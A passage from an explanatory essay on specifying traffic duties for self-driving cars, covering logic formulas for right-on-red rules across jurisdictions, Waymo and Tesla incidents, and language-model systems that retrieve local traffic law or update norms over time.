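W is the weak "until". Under the first formula, the duty lasts only while officer_stops is true, so a program that treats an unseen officer as absent will end it when a passing lorry blocks its view. Under the second, one signal creates a duty that lasts until the officer releases the car, so the engineer also has to decide what ends the duty if the officer leaves without waving anyone on.

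### A power cut, a U-turn and Tesla's red lights

In December 2025, a fire cut the power to much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights. HeadTopics reports that the cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes and that people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as California requires, and had passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and the outage produced so many requests at once that the replies came late. The company said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

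If that account is right, the rule was correct, but there were too few assistants for the cars sharing them. Suppose 50 assistants each answer two requests a minute. They can handle 100, so if 300 cars request help in the same minute, 200 are still waiting at the end of it. A fallback that works for one car therefore needs a separate test in which a whole fleet uses it at once.

In September 2025, San Bruno police saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. The Los Angeles Times does not report why the car turned, and neither a cause nor a software change seems to be public. If a Waymo car made the same turn today, police could send the company a notice of noncompliance.

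The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving concerns the simplest form of the duty, which is to stop at a red light and stay stopped. When NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2025, it noted that several incidents had happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there. A fix at one intersection is weak evidence about others, because the problem may have come from the local layout or from something the car does everywhere. NHTSA does not seem to have published a conclusion or announced a recall over the red-light incidents.

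### The same red light in two cities

In most of the United States, a driver may turn right on red after a full stop if the way is clear and no sign forbids it. In New York City, a driver may do so only where a sign allows it. Someone driving from Yonkers into the Bronx may therefore turn right at a red light with no sign in Yonkers, but not at an identical light in the Bronx.

In defeasible logic, both places share the rule r1: red ⇒ O(¬cross). Outside the city, the engineer adds:

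r5: red, right_turn, stopped, way_clear ⇒ P(cross)

r6: red, no_turn_sign ⇒ O(¬cross)

r5 > r1, r6 > r5

Inside the city, one rule replaces r5 and r6:

r7: red, right_turn, stopped, way_clear, turn_allowed_sign ⇒ P(cross)

r7 > r1

Outside New York City, a taxi that fails to see a sign may turn illegally on red, but in the city it merely waits for green. A camera that detects signs well enough for the city may therefore not be adequate in Yonkers.

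The predicate *stopped* also needs a careful definition. If the program checks only that the car stopped at some earlier moment, a stop at another junction the day before would satisfy it. The program must check that the car has stopped at the current stop line since arriving there.

A driving policy that receives only camera images cannot learn that turning right on red is legal in Yonkers but banned across the city boundary in the Bronx. Suppose half its recordings come from each side, and drivers turn on red 60% of the time in Yonkers and never in the Bronx. A policy that copies those proportions will turn 30% of the time on both sides when the images look the same, which is unnecessarily slow in Yonkers and unlawful in the Bronx. Adding the car's location as an input lets the policy learn the difference, but only for places that the recordings cover. It would still have no basis for its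 behaviour in Montreal, where the turn is banned on the whole island although the rest of Quebec allows it.

In a country that drives on the left, the turn that doesn't cross oncoming traffic is a left turn. Copying r5 unchanged would permit a right turn across oncoming traffic, with way_clear as the only safeguard. The predicate for the turn should describe a turn towards the near side of the road.

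Smirnova and colleagues found equivalents abroad for most of their Russian signs, but comparing signs doesn't show what the law requires where there is no sign. Adapting a specification to a new country therefore requires a list of these default rules as well as a list of signs.

Duties can also vary within a city. Maxwell reports that Waymo received 4,178 parking citations in San Francisco in 2025 and 4,131 more by mid-July 2026. The most common reason was stopping in a space reserved for other vehicles, such as tour buses, and one stretch of kerb near Pier 39 accounted for 577 citations. These totals don't show whether the cars lacked the rules for particular kerbs or the company put up with the fines, which averaged about $115.

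### Loading the local rules

Loke (2019) suggested in *Robot-Friendly Cities* that robots might download different behavioural rules as they move between areas. This suits written rules well, but someone has to publish them in a usable form, with exact boundaries and starting dates. In its school-bus letter, NHTSA asked Waymo whether its system's approach varies by location. Laws on stopped school buses differ between states, for instance in how they treat divided roads, so a single approach could be too strict in one place or too lax in another.

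Language models can make use of the existing legal text instead. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (2024), by Boyi Li and colleagues, describes LLaDA, which adapts a driving plan to local rules without retraining the policy that made it. LLaDA starts with a plan suited to the driver's home area and a description of the unfamiliar situation. It then searches the local traffic code for relevant passages, and a language model revises the plan to fit them. For example, at a red light in the Bronx, "stop, then turn right when clear" should become "stop and wait for green".

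A later system, described in *Driving with Regulation* (Cai et al., 2024), also retrieves passages from traffic regulations. It then uses a language model to assess the car's possible actions, treating binding rules separately from safety advice. That distinction matters for a text like the Highway Code, which contains both.

Both designs depend on finding the right passage. A search for "right turn on red" might return the state's general permission and miss the city's exception, and the revised plan would then be wrong despite appearing well supported. Even correct passages may not be enough, since adding five retrieved norms barely helped in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Careful trials would take a car across a real boundary where the rules change and count its violations on each side.

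### Rules that change over time

If a city bans right turns on red, earlier recordings of those turns become examples of unlawful driving, and the engineer has to remove or relabel them. If a city starts to allow the turns, old recordings of drivers waiting for green still show lawful driving, because the law doesn't require anyone to turn on red. But a policy trained on them learns to wait when it could go.

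New duties can be harder to write than amended ones. Since July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to issue directives that send driverless cars out of an area. As the Los Angeles Times describes it, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Maxwell reports that companies must clear their vehicles from the area within two minutes. These descriptions lead to different formulas:

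G(directive(z) → F[0,2 min] told_to_leave(z))

G((directive(z) ∧ in(car, z)) → F[0,2 min] ¬in(car, z))

A company can satisfy the first by sending a message, but the second may be impossible for a car stuck in traffic in the middle of a large area. The engineer has to settle the point from the regulation itself, since recordings made before the duty existed can't help.

People sometimes add a new rule without saying which old ones it replaces. Waldner and colleagues' robot arm coped with a rule added mid-task, but its designers had written that rule and its priority. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) derived priorities automatically from the order and scope of a person's instructions. In their example, a woman says "Do not share my medical records" and later allows her husband to know her prescriptions.

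Their program records what each instruction permits or forbids, the context in which it applies, and when the person gave it. For sensitive actions, it forbids anything that nobody has permitted. When a permission and a prohibition both apply, it compares the behaviours they cover:

| Permission and prohibition | Result where they overlap |
|---|---|
| The permission is later, and equally broad or narrower | permitted |
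| The prohibition is later, and equally broad or broader | forbidden |
| The prohibition is narrower, in either order | forbidden |
| Each covers something the other does not, in either order | forbidden |

The robot, here a chat program called SocialBot, checks the result before carrying out a plan. Olson and colleagues proved that the rules never make the same behaviour both permitted and forbidden. They also tested SocialBot on 1,536 short artificial dialogues about people's preferences, and it answered all of them correctly. The dialogues covered every combination of conflict the team had defined, but they used simple sentences and involved only one action, sharing a preference. The test therefore confirms that the program implements the rules, but gives little indication of how well it would handle a statute.

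Statutes differ from personal wishes in how a later general rule affects an earlier specific one. If the woman first lets her children know about her health and later forbids sharing her medical records, the later, broader prohibition cancels the permission. Courts, however, usually presume that a later general law leaves an earlier specific exception in place unless the legislature clearly meant to remove it. Under the calculus by Olson and colleagues, a new general ban on passing red lights would cancel an older permission to turn right on red. An engineer would have to change how the calculus handles such conflicts before using it for traffic law.

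The result can also depend on how someone encodes a rule, even if a lawyer reading the rule in English would see no difference between the encodings. For example, a city might ban right turns on red at one junction while a nearby school is open, and later permit them there. If the program stores the school hours as the context of the ban, both rules cover the same behaviour, so the later permission overrides the ban even when the school is open. If it stores them as part of the forbidden behaviour, the ban is narrower and stays in force.

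The method also treats an obligation as a permission, because it only blocks plans and never starts one. A taxi using it could stay at the line while an officer ordered it across. The method also follows one person's norms at a time, whereas a taxi in New York is subject to state law, city rules and the officer at the junction. The newest instruction should not take precedence if it comes from someone without the power to give it, so the engineer has to rank the authorities before comparing the dates of their instructions.
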